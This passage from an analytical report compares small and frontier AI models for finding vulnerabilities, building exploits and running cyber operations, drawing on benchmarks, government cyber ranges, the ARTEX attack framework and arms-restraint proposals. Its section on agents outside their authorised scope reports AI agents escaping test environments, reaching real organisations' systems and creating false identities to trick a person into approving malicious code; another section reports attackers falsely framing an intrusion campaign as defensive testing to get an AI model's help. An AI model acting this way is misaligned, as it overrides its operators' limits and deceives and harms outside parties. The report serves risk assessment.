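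Some press coverage of the test claimed more than Fort did. The Decoder headlined its article *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, but Fort wrote that Mythos was almost certainly very capable and that Anthropic had overstated how exclusive the model's abilities were.

His results are also limited evidence for narrow AI, because seven of the eight models were general-purpose and the eighth, Codestral, was a model for programming in general. One of the eight, DeepSeek R1, was also large, with 671 billion parameters, though it uses 37 billion at a time.

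### The same flaws without the hints

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested five models without the hints: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports Semgrep's results from eight runs per model on each of two flaws. When the models had to search the whole file, none of the 40 runs per flaw gave a completely correct main finding.

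The models did better when given only the single function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw and how it got past an existing check in all eight runs. For the OpenBSD flaw, the models named all three parts of the problem in only four of the 40 runs, and in one of those four the model concluded that the code was safe. The hints therefore explain some of AISLE's success, but narrowing the search to one function also explains a good deal of it.

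Semgrep did not run Mythos in the same set-up, and eight runs are few for this kind of search. A model that finds a flaw in 5% of its runs has a 66% chance of missing it in all eight. With 100 runs, the chance of finding it at least once is above 99%. Someone with a cheap model can afford the extra runs, but also has to deal with the false reports they produce.

### The cost of false alarms

Let c be the cost of one run, p the chance that it finds a real flaw, f the average number of false reports per run, and h the cost of checking a false report. Then the cost per real flaw is

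(c + f × h) / p

Suppose a large model costs $20 per run, finds a real flaw in 10% of runs and makes a false report in 5%. A small model costs $0.10 per run, finds a real flaw in 1% and makes a false report in 50%. If checking were free, a real flaw would cost $200 with the large model and $10 with the small one. If each check takes $50 of an engineer's time, the costs are $225 and $2,510. The small model is cheaper only if a check costs less than about $4. (The figures are invented.)

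In its next experiment, AISLE tried to make checking cheap. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that puts every file in a project through three steps. It has a cheap model write a briefing on the file, sends a second request to find flaws, and then runs several rounds of sceptical review to try to reject each finding. The scanner can search the rest of the code for a word but can't run any of it.

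Three models took both of AISLE's tests on the FreeBSD flaw, with three runs each on the original and the patched code:

| Model | Found the flaw: single function, one prompt | Found the flaw: whole file, scanner | Accepted the patched code: one prompt | Accepted the patched code: scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
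| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The smallest model had rejected everything without the scaffold, but with it the model could usually tell the two versions apart, even though it now had to read a whole file. GPT-5.4 also did better with AISLE's scanner, finding the same flaw in all three runs. When Semgrep gave it the whole file and a plain prompt, it produced a partly correct answer in only two of eight runs. However, AISLE and Semgrep scored answers differently, and AISLE wrote its prompts for this general class of flaw after Anthropic had published the details.

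AISLE then ran the scanner on about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. People and AI coding assistants examined the top 30 to 40 and reported several real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainer publicly confirmed at least one of them. All the scans and tests together cost under $100 in model fees.

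That figure excludes human review, which would make up most of the cost in the formula above. Fort also expects that the scanner would miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE found with its full system, as well as many complex logic errors. He reports rediscovering the FreeBSD flaw with the scanner, but not the harder OpenBSD one.

### Testing a live website

Some flaws come from the way an owner has configured a site or combined parts that are each safe, so they are not visible in any single piece of code. XBOW, which sells penetration tests (authorised attacks on a customer's systems), received early access to Mythos from Anthropic. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that Mythos missed 42% fewer website vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models also had the source code. For example, if Opus 4.6 missed 40 out of 100 flaws, a 42% reduction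 would mean that Mythos missed about 23.

Mythos did worse without access to the live site than without the source code, even though XBOW had chosen flaws that were visible in the code. This supports Fort's view that the system around the model matters a great deal, though XBOW sells that kind of access and so has a commercial interest in the result. Better models can also make up for missing information. XBOW (2026) later reported that GPT-5.5 without source code did better than the older GPT-5 with it.

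Mythos was weaker at judgement. XBOW asked several models whether scripts were safe to run against a customer's site. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general model, was right 90.1% of the time, Opus 4.6 81.2% and Mythos 77.8%. The test shows that a small model with carefully written instructions can beat a much larger one at a bounded task. It doesn't show that Haiku has better judgement, because XBOW had tuned its prompts for Haiku. Ziegler adds that, for the same money, letting GPT-5.5 work for longer often gave better results than using Mythos.

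### curl and Firefox

The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, expected a long list of problems from Mythos but received five. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, classified them as one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counts four false positives, apparently because it includes the ordinary bug. The vulnerability was of low severity, and Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

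Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite human researchers, according to Epoch AI, though Mythos didn't find any new classes of flaw.

Earlier scans probably explain part of the difference. Several AI tools had already examined curl, so Mythos could find only what they had missed. But Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 on Firefox and reported 112 bugs, all real, before Mythos found hundreds more. Firefox is far larger than curl and handles untrusted data in many more ways, so there are more places where flaws can remain.

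AISLE says it found six more vulnerabilities in curl after the developers had fixed what Mythos reported. On a company page, it also counts three recent FreeBSD security advisories as its own and three as Anthropic's. These results favour AISLE's system, but they can't show whether small models are enough, because the system uses a range of models, including Anthropic's.

Spending may also explain some of the recent rise in recorded flaws. Epoch AI found that high and critical vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch concludes that the evidence for a large jump in discovery is unclear, though Mythos probably raises fewer false alarms and is better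 at judging which flaws matter.

### Models trained for security

None of these results shows whether extra training in security helps. To measure that, a developer has to compare the same model before and after the training.

*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (IBM, 2025) describes CyberPal 2.0, a family of models with 4 to 20 billion parameters trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning about security. It reports consistent gains over the baseline models. On tasks such as matching a known vulnerability to the type of weakness behind it, the 20-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, and the smallest version came second. This is good evidence that specialised training can make up for size in classification and knowledge tasks. It is much weaker evidence about finding new flaws, and the OpenAI models were already old.

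Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, make a stronger claim, that cybersecurity needs models built for the purpose. All five authors give addresses at super-intel.ai, and the two specialised models they test are SuperIntel's own. In one experiment, each model judged 150 functions, of which 78 were vulnerable and 72 were not:

| Model | Vulnerable functions found (of 78) | False alarms (of 72) |
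|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel's defence model | 66 | 7 |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 |

The specialised model did best overall, but it made only two more detections and four fewer false alarms than Codex 5.3, a gap that could easily arise by chance in a sample this small. SuperIntel made the model by giving an open 80-billion-parameter model further training in security. Dahiya and colleagues don't report how the open model scored before that training, so it is unclear how much the training contributed to the result.

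Vulnerable functions are also much rarer in real code than in this test. Suppose that 100 functions out of 100,000 are vulnerable. At the rates in the table, the defence model would find about 85 of them and raise about 9,700 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its reports would be correct. Opus 4.7 would find about 91 and raise about 36,000 false alarms. Either model would need something else to check its reports.

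The second experiment used five web applications that SuperIntel had built, with 118 known flaws in total. The main results come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so they compare scaffolds rather than models. Claude Code found 17 flaws with a direct prompt, 36 with extra security tools, and 83 when SuperIntel's scaffold led it through a professional testing procedure. The paper's abstract gives the first two results as 4–8% and 10–19% of the flaws, but 17 and 36 out of 118 are 14% and 31%.

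Another version of the scaffold, which used fixed rules to confirm each flaw, found 68. SuperIntel's models and Claude found similar numbers in that version. SuperIntel achieved the large improvement from 17 to 83 with a general frontier model and no additional training, which supports building expert knowledge into the scaffold. SuperIntel designed both the applications and the procedure, so the procedure may suit those applications better than it would suit a customer's software.

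Specialised models do have one advantage unrelated to skill, because a state that runs its own security-trained model need not worry that a supplier will refuse its requests during a war. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three of every five legitimate tests, and SuperIntel's requests to test Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8 also failed because they looked like a security risk.

### Building exploits

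Frontier models have their clearest lead in building exploits. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced 181.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark from outside Anthropic, tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, with V8's normal defences switched on. Each model received a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. The benchmark divides progress into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. Software checks each capability without relying on another model's judgement.

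Mythos reached the final step on 18 of the 41 flaws, with up to 300 turns per attempt and no special tools from Anthropic. Among the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 reached it, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's own command-line tool. The other public models could usually reach the faulty code and often crash the program, but did not get much further.

Occasional hints from people made little difference for Mythos, which averaged 9.90 capabilities out of 16 with them and 9.55 without, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. At this stage, the model's strength seems to matter more than the scaffold, although Lee and Brumley find that a better scaffold can save time and money.

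The benchmark has commercial connections too. Brumley also works for Bugcrowd, a security company, and co-founded the firm whose machine won DARPA's 2016 contest. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and that the benchmark's creators verified the results.

Mythos's lead was smaller on *ExploitGym*, an easier and more varied test. It covers 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, with the standard defences switched off in its main setting. Mythos built working exploits for 157 of them and GPT-5.5 for 120. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimates that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend among AI models, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which Epoch describes as modestly better.

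Nobody has given AISLE's small models a comparable test. Fort asked seven of them how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and their plans were plausible, but nobody ran them. None of the plans included the method Mythos had used to deliver an attack that was too large to send at once. Fort accepts that exploitation may depend more on frontier models.

### Which stages need a frontier model?

Scanning is the stage that least requires a frontier model. A cheap model can read every file, and conventional software can pick out the riskiest ones first. Semgrep reports that combining such a filter with a language model consistently beat asking the model to search whole files. A state could scan code with open-weight models it already has.

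How well small models detect flaws depends on the flaw. A small model can recognise a missing length check, but most of the models given the exact function and a hint still missed the OpenBSD flaw. An attacker may need only one flaw that the defender's models miss, so a defender who uses only small models is relying on opponents not having a better model.

Scaffolds have helped small models most with triage. But a model that can build exploits also has an advantage in triage, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks described a similar advantage in their published accounts of Mythos for Epoch AI's readers. They said Mythos could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and so show which of them needed fixing first.

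Patching is easier for small models when the fix is short. GPT-OSS-120b proposed essentially the same fix for the OpenBSD flaw as the one OpenBSD's developers adopted. The finalists in DARPA's 2025 contest patched most of the planted flaws they found, but they had help from general models. A patch can pass every available test and still break something untested, so maintainers have to review it whichever model wrote it.

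The published results show no good substitute for a frontier model in developing exploits against well-defended software. IBM's tests of CyberPal 2.0 cover knowledge and classification, and SuperIntel's cover web applications and single functions, so neither set includes a target like V8. A state needs working exploits to break into an opponent's systems, but a state that only defends its own software can often do without them, because it can fix a flaw before anyone has proved that an attack would work.

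## Can specialised tools carry out or stop a whole cyber operation?

An exploit gets an attacker past one defence, but a cyber operation usually has to get past many and then achieve something, such as copying a company's research or stopping a factory. Specialised software can do all of this if its makers know the target in detail beforehand. General-purpose models achieved all the successes that the UK government reported in 2026 on simulated networks the attacker didn't know. By December the best of these models took over a well-protected network in every completed run, though no humans were defending it. Narrow tools are still good at blocking familiar attacks quickly, but a person or a more general system has to work out what an unfamiliar attack is doing.

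### Steps that depend on one another

Suppose an attacker controls one office computer and wants the designs on a research server. The attacker has to learn which other machines exist, which accounts can reach the server, and how to get into one of those accounts. Each finding changes what the attacker needs to learn next. If the first stolen password belongs to a contractor who looks after the printers, the attacker has to find out what that contractor's account can access, a step nobody could have planned for.

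Narrow tools exist for many of these steps, and human attackers have used them for decades. One program lists the machines on a network and another tests them for known flaws. A person reads the results and chooses what to do next. Without that person, the tools can carry out the whole operation only if somebody has worked out the choices in advance.

Stuxnet, a specialised piece of malware, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Most outside experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the makers could not steer the program once it was inside and had to build their knowledge of the plant into it. The program copied itself from computer to computer and searched for industrial controllers with a particular arrangement of motor drives. Where it found them, it changed the speed of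 the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Everywhere else, its destructive part stayed inactive. It reached roughly 100,000 computers, and analysts estimate that it broke about 1,000 centrifuges.

Stuxnet contained no AI, so it is good evidence that narrow software can carry out a whole operation. But people had already done the work that required general intelligence. They had to learn how the plant was laid out, and they reportedly tested the program on centrifuges of the same type. If Iran had switched to another make of motor drive, the attack would have stopped working until somebody rewrote the program. The approach suits a state with years to prepare for an attack on one valuable target that rarely changes, but it would be little use for attacking thirty companies with unfamiliar networks next month.

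### The 32-step range

Early tests of AI hacking mostly used separate puzzles. In a contest that the training company Hack The Box ran in April 2025, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as the human teams did. The human teams did far better than the AI teams on the final multi-step challenges, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025).

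The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built simulated networks called cyber ranges to measure these longer tasks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. The range has no active defenders and lacks the usual defensive tools, and AISI does not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alert.

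| Model | Completed all 32 steps | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading closed models in the same assessment as Kimi K3 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the first GPT-5.5 result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the later one and the result for the newer Mythos. The last two rows come from a joint British and American assessment in July 2026, described in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

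With only ten runs each, the two versions of Mythos would differ by at least three completions about one time in four even if both had the same true success rate of 45%. The rise from no completions to six or seven is much harder to explain by chance.

Small differences in reliability at each step have a large effect over 32 steps. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finishes 10% of the time would complete each step about 93% of the time, and one that finishes 60% of the time would complete each step about 98% of the time. But the steps probably aren't equally hard. A model with a 93% chance at every step would complete 12 steps on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17. A few difficult steps probably stop most runs, much as the weakest step limits success in the ten-step example at the start of the report.

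AISI also has a seven-step range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts. The target is of the same general kind as Stuxnet's, and the model had no built-in plan of it, but completing seven steps in an undefended simulation is far easier than attacking Natanz.

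### A harder network

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators must use a dedicated workstation, and endpoint protection (software that detects and blocks malicious activity) runs automatically. AISI planted no route through the network and told the models only to gain administrative control of the research part.

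Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is above 78%.

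AISI reports that the models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. Someone making a fixed set of narrow tools for the same task would have had to foresee what those experiments revealed.

The test was easier than AISI intended. A set-up error let the models reach internal systems from the start, so the result doesn't show that they could have got in from outside. An important Windows defence was switched off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and a better scaffold or a larger budget might improve it.

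Costs have also fallen. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) estimated in April that one successful run by Mythos on The Last Ones cost about $2,900–3,500, while a human expert would charge $1,750–2,625 for 14 hours. If the expert needed 20 hours, which is AISI's figure, the two would cost about the same. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the harder range, Zero Energy, cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. Nobody has published a human time for Zero Energy, but most experts would charge more than $168.

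Models have improved much less at hiding from defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a separate evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tests, the two models scored 52% and 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so its definition of "hardened" was probably stricter than AISI's.

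AISI's April and May 2026 reports on The Last Ones name only general-purpose models, so they can't show how well an agent trained only for intrusion would perform. The nearest case is GPT-5.3-Codex, a general model with further training in programming. It completed fewer steps on average than Opus 4.6, which AISI ranked second to Mythos. This result is only weak evidence against specialisation, because the two models come from different companies and GPT-5.3-Codex had only five full-length runs.

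### Campaigns against real organisations

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had built a scaffold around Claude Code and falsely described the work to it as defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, including finding weaknesses, moving through networks and sorting stolen data. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

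People had chosen the targets and built the scaffold, and they approved the major decisions. Knutsson's *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* notes that they also had to check the model's findings, because it sometimes invented credentials or mistook public data for secrets. If people did 10–20% of the work, the same group could in principle run five to ten times as many operations as before. But it isn't clear what Anthropic counted as a unit of work, and the work people did included the most important choices.

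A year later, in July 2026, a similar scaffold became available for anyone to download: ARTEX, an open-source program for authorised security testing. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, it takes a target and an objective, divides the objective into smaller tasks, and assigns these to specialised agents that use existing security tools. This looks like the collection of bounded services that Drexler proposed, but ARTEX has no model of its own, and its agents run on general-purpose models that the operator chooses. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI found attackers mostly used Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash family. These models are cheap and reasonably capable, and they rarely refuse when the user describes an attack as a test.

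Most ARTEX attacks seem to fail. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that a Chinese espionage group used it against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, about 4.5%. In an attack through the software company ConnectWise, another group tried to enter more than 2,250 customers' systems, and investigators found that it had compromised at least 162, about 7%.

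A success rate like that is enough for a criminal who will accept any victim. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 50 targets has a 92% chance of getting into at least one, while a state that needs to enter one particular defence ministry has only a 5% chance. The victims were also often easy targets. International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that the South Korean financial institutions in one campaign lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

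### Where narrow detectors help

A narrow detector looks for one kind of sign in one kind of data. It might compare files with known malware, or flag an account that logs in from two distant countries within an hour. It can check every event as it happens, using very little computing power. The FBI's advice on ARTEX relies partly on such signs, including bursts of automated requests, unexpected changes to credentials and large data transfers. ARTEX generates a lot of suspicious traffic, so fairly simple rules can detect it.

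A long operation also gives a detector many opportunities to catch it. If each of 32 steps independently has a 5% chance of setting off an alert, the attacker gets through unnoticed 19% of the time. At 10% per step, this falls to 3%.

However, an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. Suppose a company's detectors raise 1,000 alerts a day and an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If the company has seven, two-thirds of the alerts go unchecked. Even checking an alert the next morning may be too late, because in the fastest ARTEX cases the attacker went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

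Many alerts also require an investigation across several systems. Suppose a detector reports that an engineer's account copied 40 gigabytes of files at two in the morning. The engineer may be preparing for a trip, or somebody may have stolen the password. To find out, an analyst might need information that no single detector covers in full: travel bookings, the account's activity on other machines, and whether a colleague's account behaved the same way last week.

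Software can take over some of the investigation. *Hephaestus* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft system that sorts incidents, recommends actions and retrieves similar cases from a large record of past incidents. Such a system should work well when a new incident resembles an old one. For an unfamiliar incident, a general model can at least read the different records together and suggest an explanation, which the analyst then has to check.

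General models can also help defenders before an attack. For two weeks, AISI had several frontier models search a staging version of its research platform for configuration errors, and its staff fixed several real problems. Two British government pilots used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. These results are encouraging, but without a comparison with conventional scanners, they don't show how many of the problems needed a frontier model.

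Automatic response is riskier than detection. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in hospitals or industrial plants the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. A rule that shuts down a plant's control system by mistake could cause the disruption the attacker wanted, whereas a narrow rule that wrongly disconnects one laptop does little harm.

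### Can narrow defences hold against a general attacker?

Zero Energy is the closest available test of whether specialised tools can stop a whole cyber operation. Automated endpoint protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts, and the two attacking Astra models won all 23 completed runs. Even allowing for the set-up error, the result counts against installing security software and leaving it unattended.

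It is much weaker evidence against narrow tools backed by a good security team. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the test gave no evidence that a model could evade such a team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The middling evasion scores in Irregular's evaluation also support this. A skilled team with narrow detectors can probably still stop many of these attacks if it is watching at the time and can respond within hours.

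Much of the NCSC's advice needs no AI. It tells organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fix flaws within hours and protect administrators' accounts. In the Zero Energy results, the Astra models found routes that nobody had planted through a network with better security than many real companies have. Woodward and Rogoyski's earlier claim that AI exploits existing gaps and does not yet create access where basic security is sound now looks too strong. Good basic security still removes the easy routes and forces an attacker to use a better model.

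### Are open-weight models close enough?

A state with no frontier developer of its own can rent a closed model or run an open-weight one. It can lose access to a rented model. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a state has already downloaded, but such models are less capable than frontier models.

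Haigh, citing AISI, puts open models four to six months behind closed ones and expects them to reach Astra's level in cyber operations during 2027. The range results fit this estimate, since Kimi K3, released in July 2026, got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.6, released in February. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in an average of 20. The assessors had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less from those models than the assessors did.

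A lag of a few months can still make a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in August 2026, failed Zero Energy every time, while GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, succeeded in every completed run. In December, a state five months behind would have had a model roughly at Sol's level.

How much this matters to a defender depends on the attacker. Suppose a new frontier model can find a weakness in a network that no earlier model could, and an equally capable open-weight model appears five months later. If the attacker has the frontier model and the defender has only open-weight ones, the network is exposed for five months plus the time a repair takes. If both use open-weight models, the defender can find the weakness as soon as the attacker can, and the network is exposed only for the time a repair takes. The ARTEX attackers mostly used open or inexpensive models, but the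 intelligence service of a country with frontier developers could use better ones.

When a frontier model abroad finds a flaw in widely used software and the maker fixes it, everyone who installs the update benefits, including the defending state. But nobody else will find the mistakes in that state's own network settings.

An older open-weight model is enough to attack weak networks. A model that completes The Last Ones, a cyber range, in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Failed attempts have no consequences on the range, but a real defender may notice the first one and block the route.

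### Agents outside their authorised scope

The flexibility that lets a general agent cope with an unknown network also makes it harder to confine. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed incidents from security tests, which The Indian Express summarised. OpenAI's agents left their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, which it blamed on misconfigured test environments. AISI reported that agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol engaged in potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations. One agent created false identities to try to get a person to approve malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI stopped the activity.

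AISI stressed that it had deliberately given its agents internet access and disabled the companies' safeguards, so they had not escaped from a sealed environment. Anthropic's three cases amount to about one run in 47,000, but this rate is a poor guide to military use because test environments are usually meant to be closed off from the internet, whereas a military agent would work on live networks from the start.

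Such behaviour would have consequences for an armed force that a software company doesn't face. An agent ordered to reach an enemy's supply records might go through a hospital or a neutral country's ministry if that was the easiest route. The neutral country could reasonably treat the intrusion as an attack by the state that launched the agent. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of the NCSC, said after the incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough, and this applies even more when another government has already noticed the act.

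Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". They argue that the models followed instructions to find paths through a computer system, and that people had failed to enforce any boundaries. This explains the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fairly well, but AISI's less well, since the British AI minister described those agents' actions as deliberate, deceptive and unrequested.

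They also point out that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure. A laboratory, for example, can put a barrier around its test network. But a military operator whose agent is inside an enemy's network doesn't control the connections there and may lose contact with the agent.

Narrow software can go beyond its target too. NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence launched against Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House assessment. Unlike Stuxnet, it did not check that it had reached the right target before doing damage. A check like Stuxnet's in a general agent's scaffold could limit some destructive actions, but the agent may find routes and methods its operators never considered, so they can't list everything it should not do.

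## Could a state give up general AI and remain secure?

A nuclear-armed state could probably give up general AI without inviting an invasion. But it would fall behind in cyber operations, and a rival might use general AI to invent a weapon that the state couldn't counter. A state without nuclear weapons would take a bigger risk. The best-known proposals for restraint would restrict only the most capable general models, or those that people can't reliably control, and would let armed forces keep at least some others. Even these limits would be hard to agree on, because inspectors can count computer chips much more easily than they can tell what a model can do.

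### Tegmark's tool-AI strategy

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the case for restraint in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He was replying to the "entente" strategy of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In that strategy, a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries, and use military superiority and a share of AI's benefits to win other countries over. Tegmark's alternative has five premises:

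1. Companies will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it.
2. An uncontrolled AGI would take power from the country that built it as well as from its rivals, so nobody can win a race to build one.
3. Tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that serves specific goals, can supply almost everything people now want from AI.
4. Each country has selfish reasons to set safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and AGI would currently fail them.
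5. Once the United States and China have each set such standards, both will want to align them and to press other countries to follow.

Tegmark concludes that countries should go "full steam ahead" with tool AI but keep AGI out of use until its makers can show that they control it. Because he considers AGI so dangerous, he would apply this standard to its development as well as its use.

Tegmark's definition of tool AI depends on control rather than narrowness. It includes a general model that drafts supply plans for an officer to check, but excludes a single-purpose drone that its owner can neither predict nor stop. A state could therefore follow his strategy and keep most of the general models that the Pentagon now offers its staff. Evidence about whether narrow systems can replace general ones bears on his strategy only indirectly.

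Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI because military leaders don't want to lose control of it. But wanting control doesn't guarantee it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and reached another company's systems. Tegmark could consistently reply that such agents aren't tools, but then tool AI would exclude some of the systems that a cyber command would most like to have.

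He wants developers to prove control with numbers, and cites jet engines, which have a less than 0.0001% chance of failing in any given hour. Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence takes about three million hours without a failure. A developer could affordably reach that total by running 1,000 copies of a model for 125 days, but the result would mean little if the model behaved differently in the test than in a war.

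The premise about national self-interest seems the weakest. A dangerous drug mostly harms the country that approves it and gives that country no power over others, whereas a dangerous AI system might also harm other countries and give the country that approves it power over them. Governments also often exempt their armed forces from civilian rules, and the European Union's AI Act excludes military uses. A country could so keep AGI away from consumers while its defence ministry built it.

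### Limits in three other proposals

Anthony Aguirre, also a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) defines the danger as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under his proposal, developers of a system with all three would be strictly liable for any harm it did, so a victim wouldn't have to prove fault. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that they can guarantee its safety.

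Aguirre counts a self-driving car as permitted because it is autonomous but narrow. A drone that homes in on a marked vehicle would also be permitted, as would a very capable general model that only answers a planner's questions. A frontier model that navigates an enemy's network on its own is autonomous, general and very capable, so it would face the strictest rules. However, liability may not restrain an armed force, since governments are often immune from lawsuits over military action.

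Aguirre's limits on computation would matter more. He would cap the total computation that goes into any model's output at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the rate at which a system runs at 10²⁰ operations per second, by his figures roughly the output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Narrow weapons fall far below these limits. Suppose a missile's image-recognition program needs 10 billion operations to process a picture and three times as many to train on one. Training it on 800,000 pictures, 100 times each, would take 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one 400-millionth of the cap on total computation.

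The cap would restrain general models less each year. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at the same rate, in five years a developer could do with 10²⁵ operations what now takes 10²⁷, and the cap would have to fall about a hundredfold to keep the same systems out of reach.

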